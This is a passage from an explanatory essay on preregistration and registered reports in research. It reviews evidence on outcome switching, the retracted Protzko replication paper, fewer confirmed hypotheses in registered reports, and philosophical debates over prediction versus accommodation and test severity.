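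These counts do not show that researchers changed outcomes to get better results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that found eight studies of how switching outcomes affected results. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The plans in COMPare were often good enough to expose the discrepancies, but checking each trial took one to seven hours, and the journals had evidently not done this before publication.

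### A plan for a different analysis

Researchers can also write a plan after they have seen the results. A time stamp shows when they filed the plan, but not when they first looked at the data. Claesen and colleagues meant to record which plans researchers had filed during or after data collection, but found that this was not feasible. In trial registries, researchers can edit an entry after the trial has started, so Goldacre and colleagues had to retrieve archived versions to find the original plans.

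Some of preregistration's leading advocates were involved in an embarrassing case of choosing an analysis after the data were in. In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues on whether better methods make findings easier to replicate. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists behind the Beatles experiment. Over six years, four laboratories had tested their own new discoveries and replicated one another's, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. In *the reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science announced that the replications of 16 discoveries had found effects averaging 97% of the size in the original laboratories' confirmatory tests, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The paper reported a replication rate of 86% and attributed it to the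 laboratories' "rigour-enhancing" practices.

The paper also stated that its authors had preregistered all their analyses, including those for the project as a whole. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer dispute this in their critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. The project's original plan was to test for a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon could weaken it. The laboratories found no such effect. The published paper put most of that result in the supplement and focused on replicability, which the plan had not covered.

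In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica (2023), a computer scientist who signs her posts on Gelman's blog with only her first name, describes going through the project's files. She found one plan from 2018, for an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and another from 2019, for exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. The team added the files containing the main results about a year later. Those results depended on an unusual definition of replicability, which counted any significant result in the predicted direction and included laboratories' replications of their own findings. Without a plan for the main analysis, readers could not know whether the team chose this definition before or after seeing the figure it produced. Jessica suspects that the team's reputation made reviewers less inclined to look for a plan.

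The journal investigated for more than seven months, with Jessica as one of its reviewers, and retracted the paper in September 2024. The grounds in the retraction notice, quoted in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), included the lack of preregistration for the title's claim, a misstatement of what the study was designed to test, and the choice of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The authors said they were embarrassed by their "elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). One of the two critics replied under Jessica's post that this was not an embarrassing mistake, because the paper had obscured the study's original purpose. Gelman commented there that many published papers have similar faults and that journals seldom retract them.

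### When to depart from a plan

Following a plan can sometimes make a study worse. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens describes five situations in which a researcher may need to depart from one. All five could arise in the walking study:

- **An unforeseen event.** A fire alarm interrupts a session.
- **An error in the plan.** Someone typed 14 words instead of 40.
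- **Missing information.** The plan has no rule for a student who writes some of the words in another language.
- **A violated assumption.** So many students recall all 40 words that the planned test is unsuitable.
- **A false auxiliary hypothesis**, meaning a background assumption on which the test relies. The researchers assumed that students told to sit would sit, but half of them paced the corridor.

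Lakens proposes judging a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A severe test would probably show a claim to be false if it were false. Dropping three forgetful walkers after seeing the averages makes the test less severe. If the researchers decide, before comparing the groups, to use extra money to recruit 150 students for each, they make it more severe. Leaving out the students who heard the fire alarm may make the conclusion more valid, because their scores partly measure the effect of the alarm.

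As with the cutoffs for reaction times, a good reason for deviating from the plan can also be convenient for the researchers. Readers therefore need to know why the researchers made the change, when they made it, and what they had already seen.

Willroth and Atherton (2024) count any discrepancy between the plan and the final article as a deviation, and offer a template for reporting deviations. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* provides a similar form online. Claesen and colleagues recommend explaining each deviation in the article and running the analysis with and without it. One team in their sample excluded eight participants under a rule in its plan. It also excluded four who had clearly ignored the instructions, which the plan did not cover. The team reported the two groups separately and said that keeping the four would not have changed any result. If the two analyses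 had given different results, readers would have had good reason to treat the unplanned one as exploratory.

### Other guards against flexible analysis

Physicists often use blind analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. They may add a secret number to the data or conceal the region where a new particle would appear. A team at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, without knowing the exact rate of the clock that timed the measurements. Two people outside the team kept the rate secret until the physicists had finished their analysis and voted to reveal the result in 2021. Unlike someone bound by a preregistered plan, a blinded analyst can respond to surprises in the data, such as a faulty detector, without knowing which choice will give the answer they want. The method works only if the analyst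 cannot guess the answer from the data that remain visible.

Researchers who cannot foresee the right analysis can hold out some of their data. They explore one part freely, choose a hypothesis and a test, and then run that test once on the part they have not seen. Machine-learning researchers routinely evaluate their systems on held-out data. Holding out data leaves a smaller sample for the final test. If the walking study held out half of its 200 students, its power to detect a two-word advantage would fall from 80% to about 50%. The held-out data also lose their value if researchers test on them repeatedly, because each test is another chance to find something by luck.

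A multiverse analysis reports the result of every reasonable path instead of choosing one. With three rules for exclusions, two ways of scoring the answers and four sets of control variables, the walking study would require 24 analyses. Gelman and three colleagues introduced the method in 2016 using data from Durante and colleagues' research on ovulation and voting, and showed that the conclusions depended heavily on such choices. Researchers still have to decide which paths are reasonable, and they could hide a real effect by including poor analyses or leave out the paths where a false effect disappears. All 24 results would also come from the same students, so 20 significant results would be much weaker evidence than 20 successful studies.

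## Registered reports and the measured effects of committing in advance

A good plan, blind analysis and held-out data help keep a result honest, but they don't ensure that it gets published. Researchers can follow a detailed plan exactly, find no effect and then fail to interest a journal. Peter Clayson and his team looked for the results of 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that measured the brain's electrical activity. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 92 had so far led to published papers, and 15 of those fully followed their plans. Some of the other studies were probably unfinished, but an outsider cannot tell how many produced results that nobody wanted to publish. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026) describes an ongoing effort in economics to trace hypotheses in the American Economic Association's registry eight to nine years after researchers filed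 them, to find out how many have never had a reported result.

A registered report deals with this problem by having the journal make its decision before the results exist. More than 300 journals now offer the format.

### Two rounds of review

For a registered report, researchers first submit an introduction, hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan. The team behind the walking study, for example, would send a journal its reasons for expecting walkers to remember more, along with the word list, the sample size and the planned test. The reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study could answer it. If they point out that many students will recall all 40 words, the team can lengthen the list, because no student has seen it yet. Once the editor is satisfied, the journal grants acceptance in principle, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results if the researchers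 follow the approved plan and interpret their findings sensibly. The researchers then collect their data.

For the second review, the authors add the results and a discussion. The reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They cannot recommend rejection on the grounds that the walkers remembered no more than the sitters, or because of a new objection to the method. The authors can add exploratory analyses if they label them as such. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, the authors can make only minor changes to the approved plan, and only with the editor's permission.

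| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Reviewers assess the plan | Flaws in the design that nobody could repair later, and reviewers who find fault with a method because they dislike the result |
| The journal accepts the paper in principle | Publication bias, and much of the authors' motive for p-hacking |
| The authors collect and analyse data under the approved plan | P-hacking, and hypotheses rewritten to fit the results |
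| Reviewers compare the paper with the plan | Undisclosed deviations and exaggerated conclusions |

Preregistration alone addresses only p-hacking and hypotheses rewritten to fit the results. Researchers still have a reason to want a significant result, because journals can favor papers that have one.

*Registered Reports: A Method to Increase the Credibility of Published Results* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) introduced an issue of the journal *Social Psychology* that contained only preregistered replications. The editors received 36 initial proposals, accepted 14, and invited the original researchers to review the plans. When two teams submitted papers with far fewer participants than they had promised, the editors made them collect more data before accepting the papers.

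Readers can do such checking themselves only if they can see the plan. *Cortex* did not at first require authors to publish their plans, and other journals copied this policy. In 2018, only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required a public plan. A later count found that 87% of 213 journals required one.

### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

If registered reports reduce bias, they should contain more failed predictions than ordinary papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology as of November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

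Most of the ordinary papers came from journals that did not publish registered reports, so the journals may have differed in other ways. O'Mahony (2023) addressed this in her doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period. She also coded every hypothesis instead of only the first. Excluding articles with no identifiable hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles. On average, the registered reports fully or partly supported 46% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% in the ordinary articles. For full support alone, the averages were 35% and 62%.

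O'Mahony had also expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly, since reviewers had examined them in advance, but the share of clearly identifiable hypotheses was about the same, at 69% in registered reports and 68% in ordinary articles. Reviewers may not be demanding enough, or, as O'Mahony also suggests, some researchers may write the hypotheses for ordinary articles after seeing the results, when it is easy to be precise. In a much smaller comparison of 12 articles of each kind, she found signs of this only in the ordinary articles.

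Parapsychology offers an unusual check, because most scientists think the effects it studies do not exist. Wiseman and colleagues reviewed the *European Journal of Parapsychology* for the years when it accepted some papers before data collection. An assistant removed the pages that showed how each paper had been accepted, so that the two coders would not know. In the 25 papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 hypotheses (8.4%) had significant support, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the other 35.

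If psychic powers do not exist, about 5% of honest tests should be significant. The 95% confidence interval for the share of significant tests ran from 4.0% to 16.8% in the papers accepted in advance, which includes 5%, while the interval for the others started at 21.5%. The difference did not seem to depend on which psychic ability the researchers were testing or on when the journal published the paper. But authors chose whether to submit in advance, and those who did may have run more careful experiments.

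The drop was even larger in medicine, where the change was compulsory registration rather than acceptance in principle. Wiseman and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Kaplan and Irvin of trials that tested drugs and dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease. Of the trials published before the United States introduced compulsory registration in 2000, 57% reported a significant effect, compared with 8% of those published afterwards. Registration makes it harder to switch outcomes, which would explain at least part of the fall. But other things also changed between the two periods. For instance, patients in the later trials may already have been taking effective drugs, which would leave less room for a new one to help.

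Registered reports yield fewer positive results, which would be little improvement if the studies were also worse. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes how Soderberg and colleagues tested this by asking 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and half came from the same journals and covered similar topics. Each researcher read one registered report and one comparison paper, in random order. They rated the question and method before seeing the results, then the analysis and findings, and finally the paper as a whole.

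The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. Their advantage was large for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but slight and uncertain for novelty, so the format did not seem to produce dull research. The researchers only partly disguised the papers, so some reviewers may have recognised the format and favoured it. But reviewers who said they were neutral or sceptical about registered reports also rated them higher, which makes this explanation less likely. Several of the researchers worked for the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format.

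### Preregistration without a promise to publish

The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, review two studies that seem to show a benefit. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median effect size, measured as a correlation, of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in others. Toth and colleagues found that 48% of results were positive in preregistered papers and 66% in others. But both teams counted registered reports as preregistered papers, so the registered reports may have produced much of the difference.

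Pick and colleagues found only one study that excluded registered reports, by van den Akker and colleagues (2024). Its researchers paired each of 193 preregistered psychology papers that had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize with an ordinary paper on a related subject from the same year. They had preregistered a prediction that the preregistered papers would contain fewer positive results. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered papers and 68% in the others. Pick and colleagues mistakenly report these figures as shares of null results, which would mean that most of the papers' predictions had failed.

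Van den Akker and colleagues found somewhat smaller effects in preregistered papers than in others, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered papers had clearly larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, and 55% of them justified their sample size with a power calculation, compared with 23% of the others.

Preregistration may still reduce p-hacking despite this result, because the team's 99% confidence interval is wide. If 68% of ordinary papers have positive results, the figure for preregistered papers could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%. That range excludes a fall as large as the one Scheel and colleagues found, but not a modest one.

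The counting method may also have hidden a difference between preregistered and ordinary papers. In the preregistered papers, van den Akker and colleagues counted one result for each registered hypothesis. Ordinary papers had no registered hypotheses, so the team counted nearly every result not labelled as exploratory or as a check on the method. This probably included many minor results, which may be why their figure for ordinary papers was so far below 96%. If researchers writing ordinary papers p-hack mainly their central hypotheses, the minor results would dilute the evidence of p-hacking.

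The share of positive results is hard to compare across studies. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) covers 2,006 sports science articles, of which only 10% were preregistered. The results supported the hypothesis in 55.5% of the 1,206 articles that stated one. A low share of positive results therefore doesn't by itself indicate that researchers committed in advance.

Even if researchers follow their plans perfectly, the share of published results that are positive might not fall. Suppose researchers preregister 100 studies and find support for their hypothesis in 44 of them. If journals publish all 44 successes but only 20 of the 56 failures, 69% of the published studies will be positive even though nobody p-hacked. If journals had promised to publish every study whatever its result, the figure would be 44%. Publication bias alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between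 van den Akker's preregistered papers and Scheel's registered reports, though the two teams counted results differently.

Another explanation is that many plans are too vague to prevent p-hacking. Evidence for this comes from economics, where registering a study often means little more than recording that it exists, and a detailed analysis plan is a separate document. Pick and colleagues describe work by Brodeur and three co-authors, who examined 15,992 test statistics from economics for signs of p-hacking, such as too many results that just reach significance and too few that just miss it.

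Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no visible difference to p-hacking. There was less p-hacking only where researchers had also written a specific analysis plan, particularly one with a power calculation. Economists who write such plans may be more careful in other ways too, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. But we would expect this result if plans reduce p-hacking by removing choices about the analysis.

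### How much of the difference is due to the format

These comparisons are observational, so the gap between registered reports and ordinary papers could have several causes. One is that registered reports include many replications. Researchers often choose to repeat a study because they doubt it, and reviewers of proposals for the *Social Psychology* issue sometimes objected that insiders already knew the original result was unreliable. However, O'Mahony notes that leaving replications out of Scheel and colleagues' comparison raises the share of positive results in registered reports only to about 50%. Replications therefore account for roughly six of the 52 percentage points between the two kinds of paper.

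Journals that offer registered reports may also have stricter rules about sharing data or reporting methods, which could discourage p-hacking in everything they publish. O'Mahony controls for this by comparing papers within the same journals, and she finds a gap of 32 points, compared with 52 in Scheel and colleagues' sample. The journals' rules may not explain the 20-point difference, because she also counted every hypothesis, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first in each paper. Researchers may put a successful prediction first in ordinary papers, which would have inflated the 96% in Scheel and colleagues' sample. O'Mahony stresses how similar the two sets of findings are.

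A harder problem is that authors may use registered reports for riskier predictions. A researcher who expects a study to fail has good reason to want a promise of publication first. Registered reports would then contain more negative results even if ordinary papers were free of bias.

The choice of hypotheses cannot easily account for a success rate of 96% in the ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis was true, studies with 80% power would have produced positive results in about 80% of honest tests, so at least 16 points of the 96% must come from something else, such as p-hacking or unpublished failures. If power was only 50%, which is more realistic for much of psychology, that figure rises to 46 points. The calculation is rough, because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, and a hypothesis with several parts has several chances to succeed.

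The figure for registered reports needs no special explanation. Studies with 90% power would have 44% positive results if a little under half of their hypotheses were true, which seems a plausible proportion for researchers testing ideas they are unsure of.

Parapsychology papers accepted in advance had less than a third as many significant results, relative to the number of tests, as other parapsychology papers. If psychic powers do not exist, riskier predictions cannot explain this difference, because all hypotheses about psychic powers are equally false. The difference could still arise if the papers accepted in advance had more careful authors.

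Existing studies do least to rule out the explanation that registered reports attract more careful authors. Someone who volunteers to have a plan reviewed may be less inclined to p-hack under any system. Soderberg and colleagues partly addressed this by including other papers by the same lead authors, but they compared quality ratings, not how often hypotheses succeeded. A similar comparison of success rates would show whether the same researchers report more failures when a journal has promised to publish them.

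The coders could also have affected the results. O'Mahony knew which articles were registered reports when she judged whether the evidence supported their hypotheses, and she had not preregistered her own study because her coding rules were still changing. An assistant independently coded most of an early sample, which helped catch mistakes but not necessarily a bias they shared. She describes her results as associations rather than causal effects.

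Together, these comparisons make it likely that registered reports remove substantial bias. They do not establish how much, and the 52-point gap probably overstates the amount.

### Do the findings replicate more often?

A lower share of positive results is only an indirect sign of reliability. A more direct test would be to replicate a sample of new findings from registered reports and a matched sample from ordinary papers, and compare how often they held up. Researchers do not yet seem to have done this on a large scale.

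Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, put the success rate across large replication projects at about 50%, which gives a rough baseline. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success. In one recent project covering the social and behavioural sciences, thirteen ways of judging the same replications gave rates from 29% to 75%. A comparison between registered reports and ordinary papers would be meaningful only if the findings of both faced the same test.

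The retracted paper by Protzko and colleagues could not have measured the effect of the practices it studied, even without its other faults, because all four laboratories used them and there was no comparison group. According to *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec*, the critics also objected that the team's 86% figure pooled repeated replications of the same effect with replications of different effects. An effect that several laboratories confirmed would therefore have counted several times.

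### What the format costs

Review of the plan usually delays data collection by several months, a serious obstacle for researchers on short contracts or with grants that require work to begin at once. Clinical researchers may also have to satisfy a journal and an ethics committee at the same time, and each can demand changes to a protocol that the other has approved. The format is a poor fit for exploratory research, where one day's result may determine the next day's experiment.

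These drawbacks have not obviously kept junior researchers away. At *Cortex*, the first author was a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher on 78% of submitted registered reports, compared with 67% of ordinary articles. Junior researchers may have more to gain from knowing early that a journal will publish their work.

Some of the delay comes from how journals organise their reviews. During the Covid-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists to review plans within 24 to 48 hours of agreeing to. Editors can also book reviewers for a fixed date while researchers are still writing. Such arrangements only work if reviewers will drop other work, which is easier to ask of them in an emergency.

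Preregistration without the extra review is less of a burden. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered papers spent about as long under review as ordinary ones, 258 days on average compared with 269. Pick and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers said that preregistration slightly lengthened their projects and added a little stress, but greatly improved their hypotheses, designs and analysis plans. This is their opinion of their own work, but it is consistent with the larger samples in preregistered papers. Writing the plan may make researchers think harder about the study, whether or not it stops them from p-hacking later.

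### The missing randomised trial

A randomised trial could separate the effect of the format from differences between the researchers who choose it and those who don't. Journals would recruit authors willing to use either format, assign each one to a format at random, and compare the results they reported. They would also have to follow up the studies that authors in the ordinary group never published, since non-publication is part of the bias being measured.

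The Center for Open Science won a grant from the US National Science Foundation in September 2022 for a randomised trial of registered reports. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* lists the award as $750,000 over four years, ending in August 2026. Nobody appears to have published results from a randomised trial of the full format.

The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes randomised trials of a more limited policy, which the same grant now supports. The policy applies when reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses. Authors in one group write a plan for the extra work, and if the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before the work is done. Authors in the other group revise their papers as usual. In a pilot at seven journals, the Center had randomised 24 manuscripts by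 the end of May 2025, five of which had reached a final decision.

The trials' main outcome is the time from submission to final decision, and the Center will also record how often authors report null results. By the time reviewers ask for more work, the authors have already chosen their hypotheses and seen their original results. The trials could therefore show whether a promise to publish changes how researchers handle the additional work, but not the effect of committing before the study began.

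## Whether it matters when a hypothesis was stated

Suppose two researchers have the same results from the walking study, in which the walkers recalled two more words than the sitters. One hypothesized beforehand that the walkers would recall more, and the other formed the same hypothesis after seeing the scores. If evidence depends only on how well data fit a hypothesis, both researchers have equal support for it. Yet the case for preregistration seems to depend on treating them differently.

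Philosophers traditionally say that a hypothesis predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed, and accommodates data that people already had. Predictivism is the view that data support a hypothesis more strongly when it predicted them. Barnes traces the dispute over this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). In the 1840s William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes might "impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not count for much with scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that any extra support comes from that reason rather than from the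 timing.

Whether data support a hypothesis does not depend only on which came first. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but scientists still took it as strong evidence for his theory. Choi (2024) notes in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that most philosophers in the debate therefore ask whether the theorist used the data to build the theory, which Einstein had not done. But this seems to make evidence depend on a theorist's private thoughts. If two scientists arrive at the same theory, and only one of them used certain data, it would be strange for those data to support the theory for one and not the other.

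It would be just as strange if it made no difference when a hypothesis was stated. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly fits a theory to her data and then announces the result as a prediction. Most people would say she had cheated, which is hard to explain if predicting the result would have given her no better evidence than fitting the theory to it afterwards.

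Most philosophers now accept some version of weak predictivism. On this view, whether a hypothesis was stated before or after the evidence was known does not matter in itself, but a successful prediction is a sign of something else that does, though philosophers disagree about what.

### What a successful prediction is a sign of

In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, which Choi retells, two people each list the results of 100 coin tosses. Adel watches the first 99, writes them down and adds that the last will be heads. Peter writes his list before anyone tosses the coin, also ends it with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, but only Peter's gives us much reason to bet on heads, because Adel had already seen the 99 results he wrote down. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who had given Peter a one-in-a-billion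 chance of having a reliable method should now be almost certain that he has one.

Marc Lange considered a version of the example in which the first 99 tosses strictly alternated between heads and tails. Adel's forecast for the last toss would then be about as convincing as Peter's, because anyone could see the pattern. Peter's success matters in the original example because the list looks random and we have no other way to tell whether it follows a pattern.

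Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist has not overfitted the data. Because real data contain random error, a curve with enough bends to pass through every point on a graph will follow the errors as well as the underlying trend, and will fit new points badly.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model M will predict new data:

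estimated accuracy = log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

L(M) is the version of the model that best fits the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-probability of −20, and a wavy curve with seven has −17. The curve fits better, but subtracting k gives it a score of −24 and the line a score of −22, so we should expect the line to predict better.

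Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who have the same data. Penny built her theory from part of the data and accurately predicted the rest, while Annie built hers to accommodate all of it. If we can calculate the scores of both theories, it doesn't matter which of them made predictions. But if we don't know what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Annie's good fit is not evidence of this, because an overfitted theory would fit just as well. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. They take no position on how often real science resembles each case.

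P-hacking is closely related to overfitting. A researcher who keeps changing the exclusions and the outcome measure until p falls below .05 is also fitting the analysis to random error. Readers of the finished paper usually cannot see how the analysis was chosen, just as people may be unable to see how Annie built her theory.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose account of error rates Rubin opposes, argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026), she explains that a properly run significance test with a p-value of .04 gives the claim a severity of .96. If the researcher searched through many tests to find that p-value, the real severity is much lower.

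Mayo argues that data can support a hypothesis built from them. The philosopher Ronald Giere had argued that they cannot, because such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mayo's reply, in which a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and concludes that the class average is the resulting number. The teacher would have reached some fitting conclusion whatever the scores were, but could hardly have reached this one if it were false. The hypothesis has therefore passed about as severe a test as possible, even though it comes entirely from the data.

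Mayo thinks the same can hold for a search. Suppose the police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database and find one match. Although they had no suspect beforehand, the match is strong evidence if false matches are rare enough for the size of the search. With a million people in the database and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match for each, an innocent person will turn up only about once in a thousand searches. If that chance is one in a million, a search of a database that does not contain the culprit will produce at least one false match 63% of the time.

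In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that was much more like the second search. Researchers compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. A correlation picked out afterwards has not passed a severe test, because such a wide search would almost certainly have found something by chance.

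Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo uses two different definitions of severity. For the class average, she asks whether that particular hypothesis could have fitted the data if it were false, but for the correlations she asks how often the whole search would produce a false finding. Mayo has replied that both definitions express the same idea, but the objection matters because Rubin's defence of p-hacking depends on judging each hypothesis by its own test.

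Statisticians who accept the likelihood principle reject the whole approach. They hold that the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so nine heads in twelve tosses are the same evidence whatever rule the person had for stopping. Mayo sees a tension between this view and the popular calls for preregistration. Richard Royall, who defends the likelihood principle, allows that the chance of being misled matters when someone plans a study, but not when they interpret the result. Even on his view, readers have to know that they are seeing all the data and not a selection.

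### Letting other people judge the test

If severity is what matters, a researcher could decide on an analysis, remember it and carry it out without writing it down. Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, accepts that a mental note would be enough to prevent bias if the researcher remembered it perfectly. People write the plan down so that others can see that they prevented bias. For Lakens, preregistration lets readers judge how severe the test was, and sometimes they will find that the study was worthless. It does not by itself make a study better or worse.

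Readers may also disagree about the same plan, depending on what they know. Lakens imagines researchers who register a test for a straight-line relationship, find nothing, and then find a significant curve. A reviewer who has seen similar curves in her own unpublished data is not troubled, because she would have predicted a curve. She then gets the raw data and learns that the team analysed its results in batches of four and stopped early. The data also include eight ways of calculating the outcome, only one of which gives a significant curve. She now thinks the result probably came from selective reporting. Both of her judgements were reasonable given what she knew at the time.

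Choi thinks this account is incomplete, because it explains what preregistration does for the scientific community but not why that should affect the evidence. He suggests borrowing from the philosopher Helen Longino, who counts an observation as scientific only if its author is open to correction by others. A simpler answer seems sufficient. Readers were not in the laboratory, so they also need to find out how a result came about, and a plan helps them do that.

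Choi's own coin example shows how much this can matter. In it, a paper reports 20 tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, which looks like strong evidence of a pattern. But the author had registered a plan for 35 tosses, got an irregular sequence, and reported only one toss from each run of heads or tails. Every reported toss happened, and readers couldn't tell from the paper that any were left out.

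Whole studies can go unreported too. Choi cites an estimate by Ensinck and Lakens that close to half of the preregistrations on the Open Science Framework remain unpublished. Anyone who judges a laboratory by its published successes, as we judged Peter by his 99 correct tosses, also needs to know about its failures.

### Weak theories and formal objections

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, summarises an argument by Szollosi and colleagues (2020) that the credibility of a result depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on the correct use of statistical tests. On this view, psychologists should work on better theories. If the walking study succeeds, for example, its plan will not show whether walking improves memory through blood flow, mood or something else. Rubin adds,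 much as Keynes did, that registering a guess can make it look more impressive than it is when it happens to come true.

One reply is that registration has two uses. According to *Reply to Ledgerwood*, the psychologist Alison Ledgerwood distinguishes registering a theory's predictions, which makes the theory falsifiable, from registering an analysis plan, which controls false positives. Someone with a poor theory still benefits from registering an analysis plan. Choi goes further and argues that weak theory makes a plan more useful, because it leaves more analyses open. In a mature science the theory often dictates the analysis, but in much of social science a researcher can find a theoretical reason for almost any choice, such as testing only men or only women. Szollosi and colleagues are right that a plan cannot turn a guess into an explanation, but this is a reason to improve theories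 as well, not to stop registering analyses.

Other critics object to reformers' formal claims. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) cites Devezer and colleagues (2021) among those who question whether using the same data twice is circular. Rubin adds that the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis has no agreed formal definition.

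This objection refutes any general rule that data cannot support a hypothesis they suggested, since the class average is a counterexample. But defenders of preregistration need only the weaker claim that choosing a test based on its result often makes a false finding more likely, which Simmons and colleagues demonstrated with simulations.

### Disclosure instead of a date

In 2020 Rubin argued that readers do not need to know whether researchers made a decision before or after seeing the data, provided the researchers show their integrity in other ways. They can explain their reasons, share their data and code, and show that other analyses lead to the same conclusion. This sometimes works well, as when Frank needed only the open data to recheck the trial of the bedtime mathematics app.

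Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that people who have made a prediction have a motive to tamper with data that threaten it, while people who fit a hypothesis to whatever they find have less reason to. Choi replies that preregistration removes this advantage of accommodation by restricting the analysis. That answers the worry about manipulation, but a registered researcher can still invent data, and Choi concedes to a reviewer that open data, not preregistration, exposes fraud.

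Disclosure falls short when readers cannot tell whether it is complete. A shared file does not show which questions the researchers deleted from it or how many earlier studies they abandoned. A plan registered beforehand at least gives readers something to compare with the file. When readers can be sure that nothing is missing, Rubin is right that knowing when a hypothesis was stated adds little.

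In his 2025 paper Rubin makes a more philosophical argument. Reformers often appeal to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. But Popper measured the severity of a test as

P(e | h and b) / P(e | b)

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. This ratio does not depend on when anyone thought of h or why they chose to report e. Popper also wanted tests that could decide between rival theories, and he relied on scientists with different biases to criticise one another. Rubin concludes that readers can judge severity in Popper's sense without a plan.

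He seems right about Popper, but readers still have to know what the evidence, e, is. Suppose background knowledge suggests that a treatment does nothing. If a researcher runs one test with 80% power, the probability of a significant result is .80 if the treatment works and .05 if it does not, a ratio of 16. If the researcher would report any success among 20 independent tests of the same hypothesis, the evidence is only that at least one test succeeded. The chance of that is 64% even if the treatment does nothing, so the ratio is at most about 1.6. Popper's critics would need to know about the other 19 tests to choose between the two figures.

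Rubin accepts that a plan helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense if researchers must follow it exactly. But advocates describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", and Rubin calculates from studies in five fields that about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviate from their plan at least once. If researchers may change the test whenever a sample turns out not to suit it, nobody can list all the tests they might have run, so nobody can calculate the error rate. But researchers who must keep to the planned test will sometimes have to run one that does not suit their data.

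Lakens answers that readers can look at each deviation and ask what other defensible analyses would have shown. Rubin is right that this does not recover an exact error rate, but an unknown rate can still have a useful upper limit. One of Rubin's examples is a researcher who switches from Student's t-test to Welch's t-test because one group's scores vary more than the other's. If each test has a 5% error rate, the choice between them cannot raise the rate above 10%. With groups of equal size, as in the walking study, the two tests give almost the same p-value, so the increase would be tiny. Knowing that this was the only departure from a detailed plan therefore tells a reader far more about the error rate than they could learn without a plan.

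### Choosing a path before registering it

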